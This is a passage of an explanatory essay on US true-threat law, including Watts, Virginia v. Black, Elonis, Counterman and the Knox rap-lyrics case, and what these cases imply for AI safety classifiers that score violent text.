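# True Threats, Rap Lyrics and Satire: What Courts Can Teach AI Systems About Judging Intent

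## Threats, lyrics as evidence, and safety classifiers: the basics

Violent language appears in threats and confessions, but also in songs, jokes, political speeches and short stories. Courts have long had to tell these apart, because a speaker can go to prison for a threat and a prosecutor may read a defendant's lyrics to a jury. Companies that run chatbots and social networks now use software to make similar distinctions on a far larger scale. The facts and stakes differ from case to case, but courts and companies both have to decide what they may infer about a person from that person's violent words.

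### A remark at a rally

On August 27, 1966, an 18-year-old named Robert Watts joined a discussion of police brutality at a public rally on the Washington Monument grounds. Someone suggested that young people should get more education before airing their views. Watts replied that he had received his draft classification and had to report for a physical that Monday, but was not going. If the Army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights" was "L. B. J.", President Lyndon B. Johnson. An Army counterintelligence investigator was in the group. A jury convicted Watts under a 1917 statute against knowingly and willfully threatening the president, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction two to one.

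In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Watts's conviction in a short unsigned opinion and ordered an acquittal. The majority reasoned that the statute required a true "threat" and that Watts had engaged in "political hyperbole". It pointed to the context, the conditional form of his remark and the listeners' reaction. Lawyers now call these the Watts factors, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

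None of the factors can be applied mechanically. Many real threats are conditional, such as an extortionist's "pay me or I'll burn down your shop." Watts's condition helped him because he had just vowed that it would never be met. The laughter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because the opinion takes it from Watts's trial lawyer, who told the judge that both Watts and the crowd laughed. Watts was also speaking in a political debate, where people exaggerate. Someone who received only the sentence about the rifle would see the condition but not the vow, the laughter or the debate.

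Justice William O. Douglas, who agreed with the result, gave a historical example of the harm that reading words literally can do. By one account, a 15th-century English innkeeper told his son that he would make him "heir to the Crown", meaning his inn, which was called the Crown. A court convicted the innkeeper of imagining the king's death, and he was hanged, drawn and quartered.

The majority did not decide what state of mind a conviction required, because it concluded that Watts had made no threat. But it had "grave doubts" about an older view that a speaker was guilty if he said the words voluntarily and with an apparent determination to carry them out.

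### A definition, and a refused shortcut

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard definition 34 years later, in *Virginia v. Black* (2003). True threats are statements in which the speaker "means to communicate", in earnest, an intention to use unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover them. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat. A ban on threats protects people from fear, from the disruption that fear causes, and from the chance that the violence will happen.

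The case concerned cross burning, which the white supremacist Ku Klux Klan had long used to signal violence. Barry Black had led a Klan rally of 25 to 30 people in a field, with the landowner's permission, where the group burned a cross some 300 yards or more from the road. Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara, who had no tie to the Klan, had tried to burn a cross in the yard of Elliott's Black neighbor, who had complained about gunfire behind Elliott's house. The Court accepted Virginia's ban on burning a cross with intent to intimidate. But the statute also treated any cross burning as sufficient initial proof of that intent, and the judge at Black's trial told jurors they could infer intent from the burning alone.

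Four justices rejected that step, and Black's conviction could not stand. They wrote that a burning cross at a rally may express ideology or group solidarity, and that crosses have also been burned in films and plays. The instruction let jurors ignore whether the cross stood on a neighbor's lawn or at a gathering of believers. "The First Amendment does not permit such a shortcut," the U.S. Supreme Court plurality concluded. Few symbols in American life are more closely tied to violence, yet the plurality did not accept a burning cross as proof of intent without its setting. That reasoning is directly relevant to any system that reacts to a word, an emoji or an image regardless of where it appears.

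### Two tests and four mental states

Courts can apply an objective test or a subjective test to a statement. The objective test depends on how a reasonable person would understand the words, whatever the speaker had in mind. The U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary* for a later Colorado case describes it as whether reasonable people hearing the comment would perceive a threat. The subjective test depends on what the speaker intended or understood.

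The definition of a true threat in *Virginia v. Black* blurs what a statement conveys with what the speaker intends, since "means to communicate" sounds like a claim about the speaker's mind. The U.S. Supreme Court separated the two in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person receiving it. "I am going to kill you for showing up late" is ordinarily not a threat because it conveys no real possibility of violence. If a statement is a threat, the state may punish the speaker only if they had a culpable mental state, which must be at least recklessness.

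Mental state, or mens rea, means what a person must have intended, known or ignored to be guilty. Federal statutes have no uniform vocabulary for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), and federal courts have sometimes turned for guidance to the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute written by the American Law Institute. The code's four levels, from strictest to loosest, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

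In an invented example of how they differ, a guitarist whose band has just fired him texts the singer, "You won't walk off that stage on Friday."

He acts with purpose if he wants her to take this as a threat of violence. He acts with knowledge if he is practically certain she will take it that way, even though his aim is not to frighten her but, say, to show off to a friend reading over his shoulder.

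Now suppose he means it kindly, as a prediction that the crowd will love her and keep calling her back. He realizes that after last week's quarrel she could easily read it the other way, but he sends it anyway. He is reckless because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the other reading never occurs to him, but any reasonable person who knew about the quarrel would have seen it, he is negligent.

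The singer receives the same eight words whether the guitarist was reckless or negligent. Only the reckless guitarist had a passing thought that the message might be read as a threat, and that thought may have left no trace. Recklessness doesn't require believing that such a reading is likely. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case about violent felonies and gun sentences, the lead opinion notes that the risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood". A driver who speeds through a crowded area may be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is well below 50%.

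The law requires different mental states for different kinds of speech. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy gives a simplified list: purpose for incitement, knowledge or recklessness for libel of a public official, and negligence for libel of a private person. So "did he intend it?" has no single meaning in law until we specify the result and the mental state.

All four versions of the guitarist also leave out whether he would hurt her, which a safety team would badly want to know. Threat law is mostly about how words affect the people who hear them. A man can send a terrifying message with no intention of acting on it, and someone who confides a plan only to a chatbot may be dangerous without frightening anyone.

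### Words as evidence of something else

In the cases discussed so far, the words themselves were the alleged crime. Most rap lyrics that reach court are instead offered as evidence of a different crime. In *Rap on Trial*, a guide for defense attorneys, Lerner and Kubrin (2021) trace this practice back to at least 1987 and count hundreds of cases. Prosecutors have offered lyrics as confessions, as circumstantial proof of an act, motive or intent, and as signs of gang membership. Nobody needs to have felt threatened by the lyrics, because the dispute is over what they reveal about an event outside the song.

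Suppose the police arrest a man for the armed robbery of a pharmacy and find on his phone a verse he wrote about robbing people at gunpoint. In a US federal court, three provisions of the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) would largely determine whether prosecutors could use the verse as evidence. Many states have close equivalents.

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is deliberately low. The official notes to the rule quote the saying "A brick is not a wall", meaning that one piece of evidence need not prove the whole case. But relevance, according to the notes, is a relation between an item of evidence and what someone wants to prove with it. A stock verse about holdups barely changes the probability that a defendant robbed a particular pharmacy, since many people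 write such verses and rob no one. If the verse described a broken camera over the pharmacy's counter, and the police had never made that detail public, it would change the probability a lot, unless he could have learned about the camera some other way.

Rule 403 then lets the judge keep relevant evidence from the jury if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. The main danger is unfair prejudice, which the notes define as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial merely because it hurts the defendant. Security footage of the robbery would hurt him more than any lyric, but properly, because it helps to show whether he committed the crime. The verse is unfairly prejudicial if it leads jurors to convict because it disgusts them or because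 they dislike the kind of man they imagine wrote it. Because the danger must "substantially" outweigh the probative value, the evidence comes in when the two are close.

The third provision, Rule 404(b), covers propensity evidence, which is offered to show that someone is the kind of person who commits crimes. A prosecutor may not use another crime, wrong or act to prove a person's character and then argue that the person acted in keeping with it. In the pharmacy case, the prosecutor could not argue that the defendant writes about robbery, so he is violent, so he probably committed this robbery. This reasoning is objectionable partly because it is weak and partly because people find it so persuasive. The notes quote a California law reform commission's warning that character evidence lets jurors "reward the good man to punish the bad man" regardless of what the evidence shows happened.

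The same rule, however, allows evidence of other acts for many other purposes, such as proving motive, intent, plan, knowledge or identity. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must normally give written notice before trial, naming the permitted purpose and explaining the reasoning behind it. Lerner and Kubrin argue that this safeguard often fails with rap, because prosecutors offer lyrics as proof of motive or intent but jurors hear them as a description of the defendant's character. They write for the defense, but they can cite a 2004 manual for gang prosecutions from the American Prosecutors Research Institute, which recommends using items such as rap lyrics to "invade and exploit the defendant's true personality".

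### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is a model, or a component of a larger system, that scores text for a kind of harm and triggers an action if the score is high enough. The text may be one message or a whole conversation. The score is a number, for instance between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the text more closely matches what the developers trained or instructed the classifier to find. The operator sets the threshold for the action, which might be a refusal by the chatbot, an account ban or human review. An operator can set several thresholds, such as a low one for review and a high one for a ban.

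A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the writer is dangerous only if someone has checked the scores against what happened and found that they match. This is hard to do for violence.

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags as dangerous. A false negative is dangerous text that it misses. Four invented messages, with invented scores, show how the threshold trades one against the other:

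| Message | What it really is | Score | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat that names the victim and the day | Threat | 0.95 | Flags it | Flags it |
| A verse about shooting a rival | Fiction | 0.80 | Passes it | Flags it (false positive) |
| "Lovely house. Old wiring, though." | Veiled threat | 0.60 | Passes it (false negative) | Flags it |
| "I'll murder you if you eat my lunch again" | Joke | 0.30 | Passes it | Passes it |

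The higher threshold misses the veiled threat, and the lower one flags both the threat and the songwriter's verse. No threshold gets all four right, because the verse scores higher than the veiled threat. Fixing this requires a better score, which usually depends on facts from outside the text, such as who received the remark about the wiring and whether the two people were in a dispute.

Courts get such facts from a hearing. A court judges one person, who has a lawyer, can call witnesses and can appeal. Watts had all of that, and his lawyer explained to the trial judge what the remark had meant, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the explanation only after a jury trial, an appeal and nearly two years and eight months. A classifier sorts millions of texts without a hearing, using whatever text and account data the operator supplies. The writer has no chance to explain before the text is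 scored.

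## Elonis and Counterman: what speakers must know about their own words

The U.S. Supreme Court found that Robert Watts had made no threat, so it could put off deciding what a speaker must know about his own words. It returned to that question in Elonis (2015), which involved a man who posted violent verse about his wife on Facebook, and again in Counterman (2023), which involved a man who sent hundreds of messages to a singer he had never met.

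### Violent verse on Facebook

In May 2010, Anthony Elonis's wife of nearly seven years left him and took their two young children. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Elonis v. United States* (2015), he began listening to more violent music, changed his Facebook name to "Tone Dougie" and posted what he called rap lyrics. He often added disclaimers that the lyrics were "fictitious" and that any resemblance to real people was unintentional, and he told another user that the writing was therapeutic.

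Elonis worked at an amusement park. Around Halloween he posted a photograph of himself holding a toy knife to a co-worker's neck, with the caption "I wish." The chief of park security, who was one of his Facebook friends, saw it and fired him. Elonis replied with a post about his keys to the park gates and his "sinister plans."

He then adapted a comedy sketch that he and his wife had watched together. In the original, a comedian explains that it is illegal to say he wants to kill the president, but legal to explain that saying so is illegal. Elonis put his wife in the president's place. His version gave accurate details of her house, named the cornfield behind it as the best place to fire a mortar at it, and included a diagram. Below the script, he linked to the original sketch and wrote that art is about pushing limits.

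Elonis's wife feared for her life, and a state court granted her a three-year protection order. Elonis wrote a verse asking whether the folded order was "thick enough to stop a bullet". In a later post, he imagined a shooting in a kindergarten class. After two FBI agents visited him at home, he wrote a verse about slitting the throat of one of them and ended it by mocking anyone who believed it.

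Prosecutors charged Elonis with five counts under a federal statute that bars sending threats across state lines to injure someone. At trial he compared his posts to the songs of the rapper Eminem, some of which describe fantasies of killing his ex-wife. Elonis said he had posted nothing "that hasn't been said already". The words may well have been similar, but their meaning differed because Eminem's listeners hear a recording by a performer known for such songs, while Elonis's wife read an accurate account of how to attack her house, written by the husband she had just left. She and several of his co-workers testified that they were afraid and took the posts seriously.

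Elonis asked the judge to tell jurors that the government had to prove he intended to communicate a true threat. The judge refused and instructed them that it was enough if a reasonable person would foresee that recipients would take the statement as a serious expression of an intention to injure or kill. In closing, the prosecutor told the jurors that "it doesn't matter what he thinks". They acquitted Elonis of threatening park visitors and employees and convicted him on the other four counts. The judge sentenced him to three years and eight months in prison.

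### Why a reasonable reader was not enough

The statute does not specify a mental state. When a federal criminal law omits one, the U.S. Supreme Court reads in whatever mental state is needed to separate wrongful conduct from innocent conduct. In an older case, a man had taken spent shell casings from a government bombing range. He knew he was taking them, but he was guilty only if he also knew that they had not been abandoned. Sending a message is likewise innocent unless the message is threatening, so the sender must have some awareness that it is.

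The government replied that its test did consider the defendant's mental state, because he had to know the contents and context of his message. Under that test, someone who mailed a sealed envelope without knowing that it held a threatening letter would not be guilty. The Court answered that the test was still a negligence standard, because courts often judge negligence by what a reasonable person who knew what the defendant knew would have realized. Elonis knew what he had written and about whom, but the jury never had to decide whether he realized how people would take it.

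In *Elonis v. United States*, eight justices agreed that negligence was not enough for a conviction and that purpose or knowledge would be. Seven of them did not decide whether recklessness would be enough, because neither side had briefed it, and did not reach the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, who would have held that recklessness was enough, complained that the majority was announcing "only what the law is not". Justice Clarence Thomas would have upheld the conviction. He objected that the majority had discarded the approach of nine federal appeals courts and left even "everyday Facebook users" in uncertainty.

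The case went back to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which upheld the conviction in 2016. It ruled that the faulty instruction was harmless because a properly instructed jury would still have convicted Elonis. That is easy to believe, given that his wife had gone to court because his posts frightened her before he wrote the verse about the bullet. He knew she had, since the verse was about the court's order.

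### Hundreds of messages to a stranger

Because *Elonis* interpreted one federal statute, states could keep using an objective test under their own laws. Colorado did, and the constitutional question came up again in *Counterman v. Colorado*.

From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer identified in court papers as C. W. She never answered and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Many messages were ordinary, such as "Good morning sweetheart". Some suggested that he was watching her, including one that asked whether he had seen her in a white Jeep. Others were hostile. One warned that staying in "cyber life" would kill her, and another accused her of being bad for human relations and told her to die. She slept badly, stopped walking alone and canceled some of her performances.

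Few of these messages would stand out on their own. A worried parent could write the one about "cyber life". The messages were frightening because there were so many, because a stranger kept getting around her blocks to send them, and because he seemed to know where she had been. A system that scored each message separately would probably classify most of them as harmless.

Colorado charged Counterman with stalking, under a provision against repeated communications that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and actually cause such distress. The prosecution relied entirely on the messages, because the only evidence that he had followed or watched her was his own claims. The trial judge asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, ruled that they were true threats, and sent the case to a jury, which convicted him.

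Nobody at the trial had to decide what Counterman understood, although this was in doubt. According to a summary of the U.S. Supreme Court case by FIRE, a free-speech organization, he has a diagnosed mental illness and believed he was conversing with the singer. The blocks are good evidence that she did not want to hear from him, but weaker evidence that he knew she feared violence.

### The majority's two questions

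Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five members of the U.S. Supreme Court, kept the objective test for what counts as a threat and added a subjective test for when the state may punish the speaker. Counterman's messages could therefore be true threats, and do the harm that threats do, even if he was not guilty.

The First Amendment does not protect true threats, but Kagan still requires prosecutors to prove a guilty mind because of the chilling effect, in which a ban on some speech also deters lawful speech near it. She writes that a speaker might keep silent because he is unsure whether his words count as a threat, fears that a court will get it wrong, or dreads the cost of a legal fight even if he would win. A purely objective test makes these fears worse, because his freedom then depends on how strangers will later read his words. Requiring proof of a guilty mind gives honest speakers some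 room for error.

The Court already required proof of a mental state in cases of incitement, libel of public figures and obscenity. Kagan acknowledged that the same requirement for threats will let some people who make real ones escape conviction because the state cannot prove what they were thinking.

That left the choice among purpose, knowledge and recklessness. Each stricter standard makes it harder to prosecute threats, which prosecutors must usually do without direct evidence of the speaker's thoughts, and Kagan presumed that each adds less protection for lawful speech than the one before. She also considered a reckless speaker blameworthy, because he has noticed a substantial risk of doing serious harm and accepted it. Defamation law has used a recklessness standard for more than half a century, and she saw no reason to protect threats more than libel.

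### Too little protection, or too much

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand, but thought a recklessness standard protected too little speech in threat cases generally. Her concurrence gives the example of a high school student who sends a classmate violent song lyrics while still learning what language is acceptable. She expected the standard to fall hardest on people whose speech outsiders misread, including religious and cultural minorities. She also argued that *Virginia v. Black* and centuries of threat statutes treat a threat as an intentional act. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined much of the opinion, but not the part arguing that a threat conviction should require purpose or knowledge.

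Sotomayor's most telling example is Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who said during a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi that people who violated the boycott would have their necks broken. In 1982 the Court treated the speech as possible incitement and protected it. She argued that Evers would have lost under a recklessness rule, since he surely knew that some people might feel threatened. Prosecutors who could not prove incitement could charge the speaker with making a threat instead.

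Kagan replied that incitement requires intent because it lies so close to political protest, whereas most speech near the border of threats does not. A prosecutor must still show a true threat before the speaker's awareness becomes relevant, and a reasonable listener at a rally allows for rhetoric. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the argument about chilled speech. Someone who hesitates over a song because it might sound like a threat has noticed the risk, so if she releases it anyway, her hesitation is evidence of recklessness. The rule most helps people who never noticed the risk, and they were not the ones keeping silent. Sotomayor's fallback would narrow the gap by requiring, if recklessness is the test, a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably threatening.

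Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Thomas, thought instead that the Court protected speakers too much. She argued that a threat frightens its victim just as much when the speaker is oblivious, and that most other kinds of unprotected speech carry an objective test. In her view, the narrow definition of a true threat and the requirement that the reasonable listener know the full context already protect innocent speakers. She noted that Counterman had struggled to name past prosecutions under objective tests that came close to punishing protected speech. She mocked the choice of recklessness as a "Goldilocks judgment" that neither side had asked for.

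Deterred speech leaves no court record, which is the best answer to Barrett's point about past prosecutions. Watts also lost before a jury and an appeals court, although both could have considered the context. Barrett compared threats with "fighting words", among other categories, but Kagan noted that the Court had not upheld a fighting-words conviction in 80 years.

Barrett's argument was stronger on consequences outside criminal law. The ruling interprets the First Amendment, so she expected it to reach restraining orders and school discipline too. A victim seeking an order might now have to prove that the person who threatened her expected to cause fear. Barrett warned that a delusional speaker who doesn't know his words are threatening could escape, as could a devious one who denies knowing it or a lucky one who leaves no evidence that he knew. Kagan's opinion does not answer her point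 about restraining orders. Sotomayor partly answered it by arguing that repeated, unwanted contact with one person raises fewer free-speech concerns than an isolated remark, so the state can regulate it more easily.

Thomas also wrote a short dissent criticizing the majority's reliance on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 ruling behind the recklessness test for defamation. He and several other justices have questioned whether that ruling is sound. Without *Sullivan*, the majority would lose its best precedent for choosing recklessness, but there would still be a case for considering the speaker's state of mind, because the majority also drew on incitement law, which even Barrett accepts requires intent.

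### Counterman's case goes home

The trial court sentenced Counterman to four and a half years, and he left prison in January 2020, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. More than four years later, on June 13, 2024, the Colorado Court of Appeals (2024) reversed the judgment against him and ordered a new trial. Colorado Politics' *Appeals court orders new trial in stalking case* (2024) reported that prosecutors would have to meet the recklessness standard at that trial. Days earlier, the same court had reversed another man's stalking conviction, the first such reversal under the new rule, according to Colorado Politics' *Appeals court reverses first stalking conviction thanks to new SCOTUS requirement* (2024).

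David Crawford's four-year relationship with a woman ended in 2018, and Colorado later charged him with stalking her based on how often he texted, called and emailed, regardless of what he wrote. A trial judge thought *Counterman* applied, but the Colorado Supreme Court (2025) held that prosecutors don't have to prove recklessness when a charge is based on repeated contact and not on content. This is close to Sotomayor's distinction. It also suggests that the practical damage Barrett feared may be smaller in stalking cases, where the pattern of contact can support the charge, than in cases about a single message.

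### Two political cases from 2026

In August 2025 Desiree Segari posted TikTok videos announcing a "new movement" called "see MAGA, shoot MAGA", a reference to President Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". She said that people should get their guns, shaped her hand into a pistol, and explained that she would know her targets by their hats. A jury convicted her under the same statute as Elonis. In March 2026 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, let the verdict stand, in a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"See MAGA, Shoot MAGA" in TikTok Video Was Criminally Punishable Threat*.

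Segari argued that the videos were satire and that her target was too vague, because nobody could count the members of a political movement. Mizelle answered that jurors could reasonably reject the satire defense and that people wearing a particular hat are easy to identify. She compared the videos to a call to shoot anyone wearing a yarmulke, which also names no individual.

That spring, Judge Gregory Frizzell in Oklahoma allowed a similar prosecution of a man named Murfin to proceed. Prosecutors allege that he wrote five posts on X in 2025 about agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, including "Every ICE agent needs shot between the eyes". Although the post described something that needed to happen rather than something Murfin would do, Frizzell held that a reasonable reader could still find a serious threat in it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Posts Such As "Every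 Ice Gestapo Needs Too Be Shot"*.

Neither judge ruled that the words were true threats. Mizelle had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the government, and Frizzell was deciding only whether a jury could convict. The reasoning that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes from both rulings is almost entirely about what the words convey, with little about what either speaker realized. That may not have mattered much in Segari's case, because she had said on camera that "fear works" and that her targets deserved to be terrified, so it is hard to argue that she didn't realize she might frighten them.

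Both cases bear on Sotomayor's warning about political speech. Murfin argued that his posts could not meet the test for incitement, which requires a likelihood of imminent lawless action. Frizzell replied that the line between threats and incitement is unclear, and that a threat need not be imminent. So a post urging others to shoot people can support a threat charge even if it does not meet the incitement test. But Frizzell relied on a 2015 appeals court decision, so the problem predates *Counterman*.

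Mizelle also cited a 2022 Florida ruling that distinguished these public posts from private fantasies. In *United States v. Baker* (1995), a Michigan judge had dismissed charges against a student who emailed a friend about torturing girls, including one in his class. The only foreseeable reader seemed to enjoy the emails, so no recipient was likely to feel afraid. The Florida judge noted that no other federal court had followed *Baker*, and that videos posted for everyone to see were different. A private chat with an AI system is closer to Baker's emails than to Segari's videos, because no person receives a threat.

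### What a text score can measure

A safety classifier that scores a message for threatening content applies something close to the objective test, because it estimates how a reader would take the words. Even that estimate requires more than the words themselves. Colorado's courts tell jurors to consider the wider exchange, the conventions of the platform, whether the message was anonymous or private, the relationship between speaker and recipient, and how the recipient reacted. A classifier that receives Counterman's messages one at a time has almost none of this information. Giving it the whole history, including the recipient's blocks and his new accounts, would improve its estimates.

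More context of this kind will not always show what the sender realized, as with the guitarist's text to his former singer. The useful evidence is about the sender. For Elonis, it included the protection order and his reaction to it, and for Counterman it might include medical testimony about what he believed. A platform may have a record of the blocks, but it is unlikely to have the court order or the diagnosis.

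Sometimes the text itself contains such evidence, as Segari's videos did. But anyone can type a disclaimer, so if an operator lowers the score whenever a user calls a threat fictional, Barrett's devious speaker will learn to do that. An operator that ignores disclaimers altogether adopts the prosecutor's position in *Elonis* that what the writer thinks doesn't matter.

An operator can avoid part of this difficulty by taking only actions that its measurements support. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company may end a conversation or remove a post because of how the words read, without deciding what the writer intended. But if it tells the police that a user intended to threaten someone, it is making a claim about the user's state of mind, which a high score on the text is not enough to support.

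## Commonwealth v. Knox: a rap song that named police officers

Jamal Knox had a better claim to be an artist than Anthony Elonis, who called his Facebook posts rap lyrics but published them as text and worked at an amusement park. Knox recorded songs with a partner under the name "Mayhem Mal" and described himself in his appeal as a poet, musician and entertainer. One of his songs named two police officers who were due to testify against him, and in 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had to decide whether he could go to prison for it.

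### The arrest, the song and the officers

In April 2012, Pittsburgh police officer Michael Kosko questioned Knox during a traffic stop. Knox sped away, crashed and ran. Police caught him and his passenger, Rashee Beasley, and found heroin, cash and a loaded, stolen gun. Knox gave a false name, but Detective Daniel Zeltner, who knew him, arrived and identified him.

While the charges from that day were pending, Knox and Beasley recorded "F--k the Police". The video shows photographs of the two men pretending to fire guns at the camera. Chief Justice Thomas Saylor (2018), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox*, printed the lyrics in full. Knox addresses the first verse to Zeltner and Kosko and accuses them of "knocking my riches". He mentions a shift that ends at three and promises an attack "where you sleep". Beasley compares himself to Richard Poplawski, who had murdered three Pittsburgh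 officers in 2009. In the last verse Knox raps, "Let's kill these cops".

A third party put the video on YouTube, and a link to it then appeared on a public Facebook page under the name "Beaz Mooga", which a police computer expert traced to Beasley. Officer Aaron Spangler, who was monitoring the page, found the link that November and alerted his colleagues. More than a thousand users watched the video in the few days it was online, according to county prosecutors Zappala, Streily and Nepa (2019), in *Respondent's Brief in Opposition to Petition for Writ of Certiorari*.

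Kosko testified that the song shocked him and made him nervous, and he gave it as one of his reasons for leaving the force and moving away. Zeltner feared for himself and his family. His department gave him time off and a security detail.

A judge sitting without a jury convicted Knox of two counts of making terroristic threats and two counts of intimidating witnesses, with one count of each crime for each officer. In Pennsylvania, making a terroristic threat means threatening a violent crime with intent to terrorize someone. The judge sentenced Knox to one to three years in prison plus two years' probation on each count, all to run at the same time. The threat and intimidation charges were based entirely on the song.

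### The factors

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether the song was protected speech or a true threat. It declined to review Knox's claim that prosecutors had not proved he meant the police to see the video. Saylor's majority read *Virginia v. Black* as requiring some inquiry into the speaker's mind, and held that a state may punish a threat made with the specific intent to terrorize or intimidate. Drawing on *Watts* and later cases, the majority looked at the song and its setting to judge Knox's intent.

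| Factor | Facts | Which way it pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two real officers, named, who were due to testify against Knox | Toward a threat |
| Personal details | A shift ending at three; an attack "where you sleep" | Toward a threat |
| Real violence | Praise for a man who had murdered local officers | Toward a threat |
| Sound | Gunfire and police sirens behind the words | Toward a threat |
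| Political content | The majority found none | Toward a threat |
| Conditions | A few lines depend on what the police do next, but others do not | Mostly toward a threat |
| Speaker's history | Police had found a loaded gun in his car | Toward a threat |
| Listeners' reaction | Both officers were afraid and changed how they lived | Toward a threat |
| Route to the targets | A third party uploaded the video, and nobody sent it to the officers | Away, but weakly, because the pair had put earlier songs online |
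| Artistic form | A rap song by performers with stage names | Away, but not enough |

The majority's finding on political content deserves less weight than its other findings, because it is hard to reconcile with the lyrics the majority quoted. Knox complains that officers draw their guns because he lives "in the hood", and Beasley says that the police "bring us no peace". Both lines are social commentary, however crude. The mistake does not clear Knox, though, since someone can protest against the police and threaten two officers in the same song.

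Some of the interpretation was also shaky. Spangler, a colleague of the two officers, explained the slang to the trial judge based on what he had picked up in the neighborhood. In a brief supporting Knox, the Defender Association of Philadelphia questioned whether this method was sound. Prosecutors could misread plain English too. Zappala and colleagues quote Knox's promise to "kill him with a Glock" without the previous line, which is about informants, so the promise seems to concern the officers.

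### Mayhem Mal and Jamal Knox

Knox's main defense was that nobody should take the song literally. The Defender Association argued that he was performing as an invented character and that the "first person homicidal revenge fantasy" is a recurring type of rap song. The ACLU of Pennsylvania added that rap is full of outrageous boasts and violent metaphors and that venting anger in music may make real violence less likely.

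The majority agreed that artists often describe violence they don't intend to commit, and that many such lyrics "cannot reasonably be understood" as sincere. But it thought Knox's song was different because he had named two officers involved in his criminal cases and made clear that he was singling them out for what they had done to him. It also declined to protect threats just because they are delivered in a particular musical style, as ABA Journal's *Rap song that threatened police officers is not protected speech* reported.

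The reply about the officers is more persuasive than the worry about giving a genre immunity, because a court could give weight to a persona without making it a complete defense. A listener can ignore a character's threats when the character's life is plainly separate from the singer's, but Jamal Knox's persona, Mayhem Mal, had the same arrest, the same co-defendant and the same two accusers as Knox himself.

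The trial judge had to find that Knox wanted the officers to be afraid. The evidence doesn't prove that he planned to kill anyone, but the law did not require that. Knox had an obvious reason to want the officers afraid, because the people he named in a song about killing police were witnesses against him. Britteny Leyva argued in a law journal article that the court misapplied U.S. Supreme Court precedent when it found specific intent, but all seven of the court's justices thought the evidence supported the trial judge's finding.

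### What the separate opinion disputed

Justice David Wecht, writing for two of the seven justices, agreed that the convictions should stand. But he objected that the majority had left open whether a state could punish threats made without specific intent, which he would have required in every case. The court later rejected that view. Justice Kevin Dougherty (2021) announced its holding that the First Amendment permits a conviction for a threat made in reckless disregard of the risk of causing fear. *Counterman* set the same minimum nationwide two years later.

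When Knox asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case, he argued that Wecht and the majority disagreed on a second point. He said Wecht would have asked both whether a reasonable person would find the song threatening and what Knox intended, while the majority had asked only about his intent. Zappala and colleagues answered that Knox had invented this conflict. They wrote that he had never denied that the song was objectively threatening, and that Wecht himself had said the majority treated the speaker's mindset as "only part of the analysis".

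They were probably right that the majority did not abandon the objective test, since it referred to what listeners could "reasonably" understand. But the majority did not settle what a reasonable listener knows about rap.

### What the rappers said a judge needs to know

A group of scholars and musicians, including Killer Mike, Chance the Rapper, Meek Mill and 21 Savage, took up that question in a brief supporting Knox's request. Their lawyers, Spiro and Thompson (2019), argued in *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* that even a casual fan would not have heard a real threat, and described what such a fan knows.

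A fan would recognize the title as a tribute to a 1988 protest song by the Los Angeles group N.W.A. The song puts a police officer on trial before a court of rappers and contains sirens and gunfire. A fan would also know about rap battles, in which performers trade elaborate threats. In one battle, a rapper screams that masked men are waiting at his opponent's home. The opponent smiles and the crowd cheers. Spiro and Thompson trace rap battles to "the dozens", a contest of rhymed insults that is more than a century old.

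The brief then applies this knowledge to Knox's lyrics. He boasts of riches but lived in public housing. He claims to have artillery that can shake the streets and promises to turn a Pittsburgh neighborhood into Jurassic Park. The brief's best point is about the shift that ends at three, which the Pennsylvania justices had treated as a sign that the rappers knew the officers' schedules. Nothing in the record showed that either officer finished work at three, but "three" rhymes with "me" in the line before and roughly with "sleep" in the line after.

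This weakens one of the more frightening facts in the case. The time, if correct, suggested that someone had been watching the officers, but they were the people best placed to know if it was wrong. Zappala and colleagues overstated the lyrics when they wrote that Knox had mentioned knowing where the officers lived, since "where you sleep" gives no address.

The comparison with rap battles is less helpful to Knox because Kosko and Zeltner, unlike the smiling opponent who could answer in kind, had not agreed to take part. They learned about the song from a colleague who was monitoring a suspect's Facebook page.

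Spiro and Thompson also answered the argument about names. In 1992, after a jury acquitted the Los Angeles officers who had beaten Rodney King, Ice Cube released a song that named two of them and described killing them. The album sold more than two million copies, and Spiro and Thompson say that nobody believed he meant to kill the officers. So naming a real officer in a violent song does not by itself make the song a threat. But Ice Cube was a famous performer reacting to a national scandal, and the officers he named were not about to testify against him.

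The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the rappers' brief for filing but refused to hear the case in April 2019, according to the docket on Certpool. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

### A father's song for a judge

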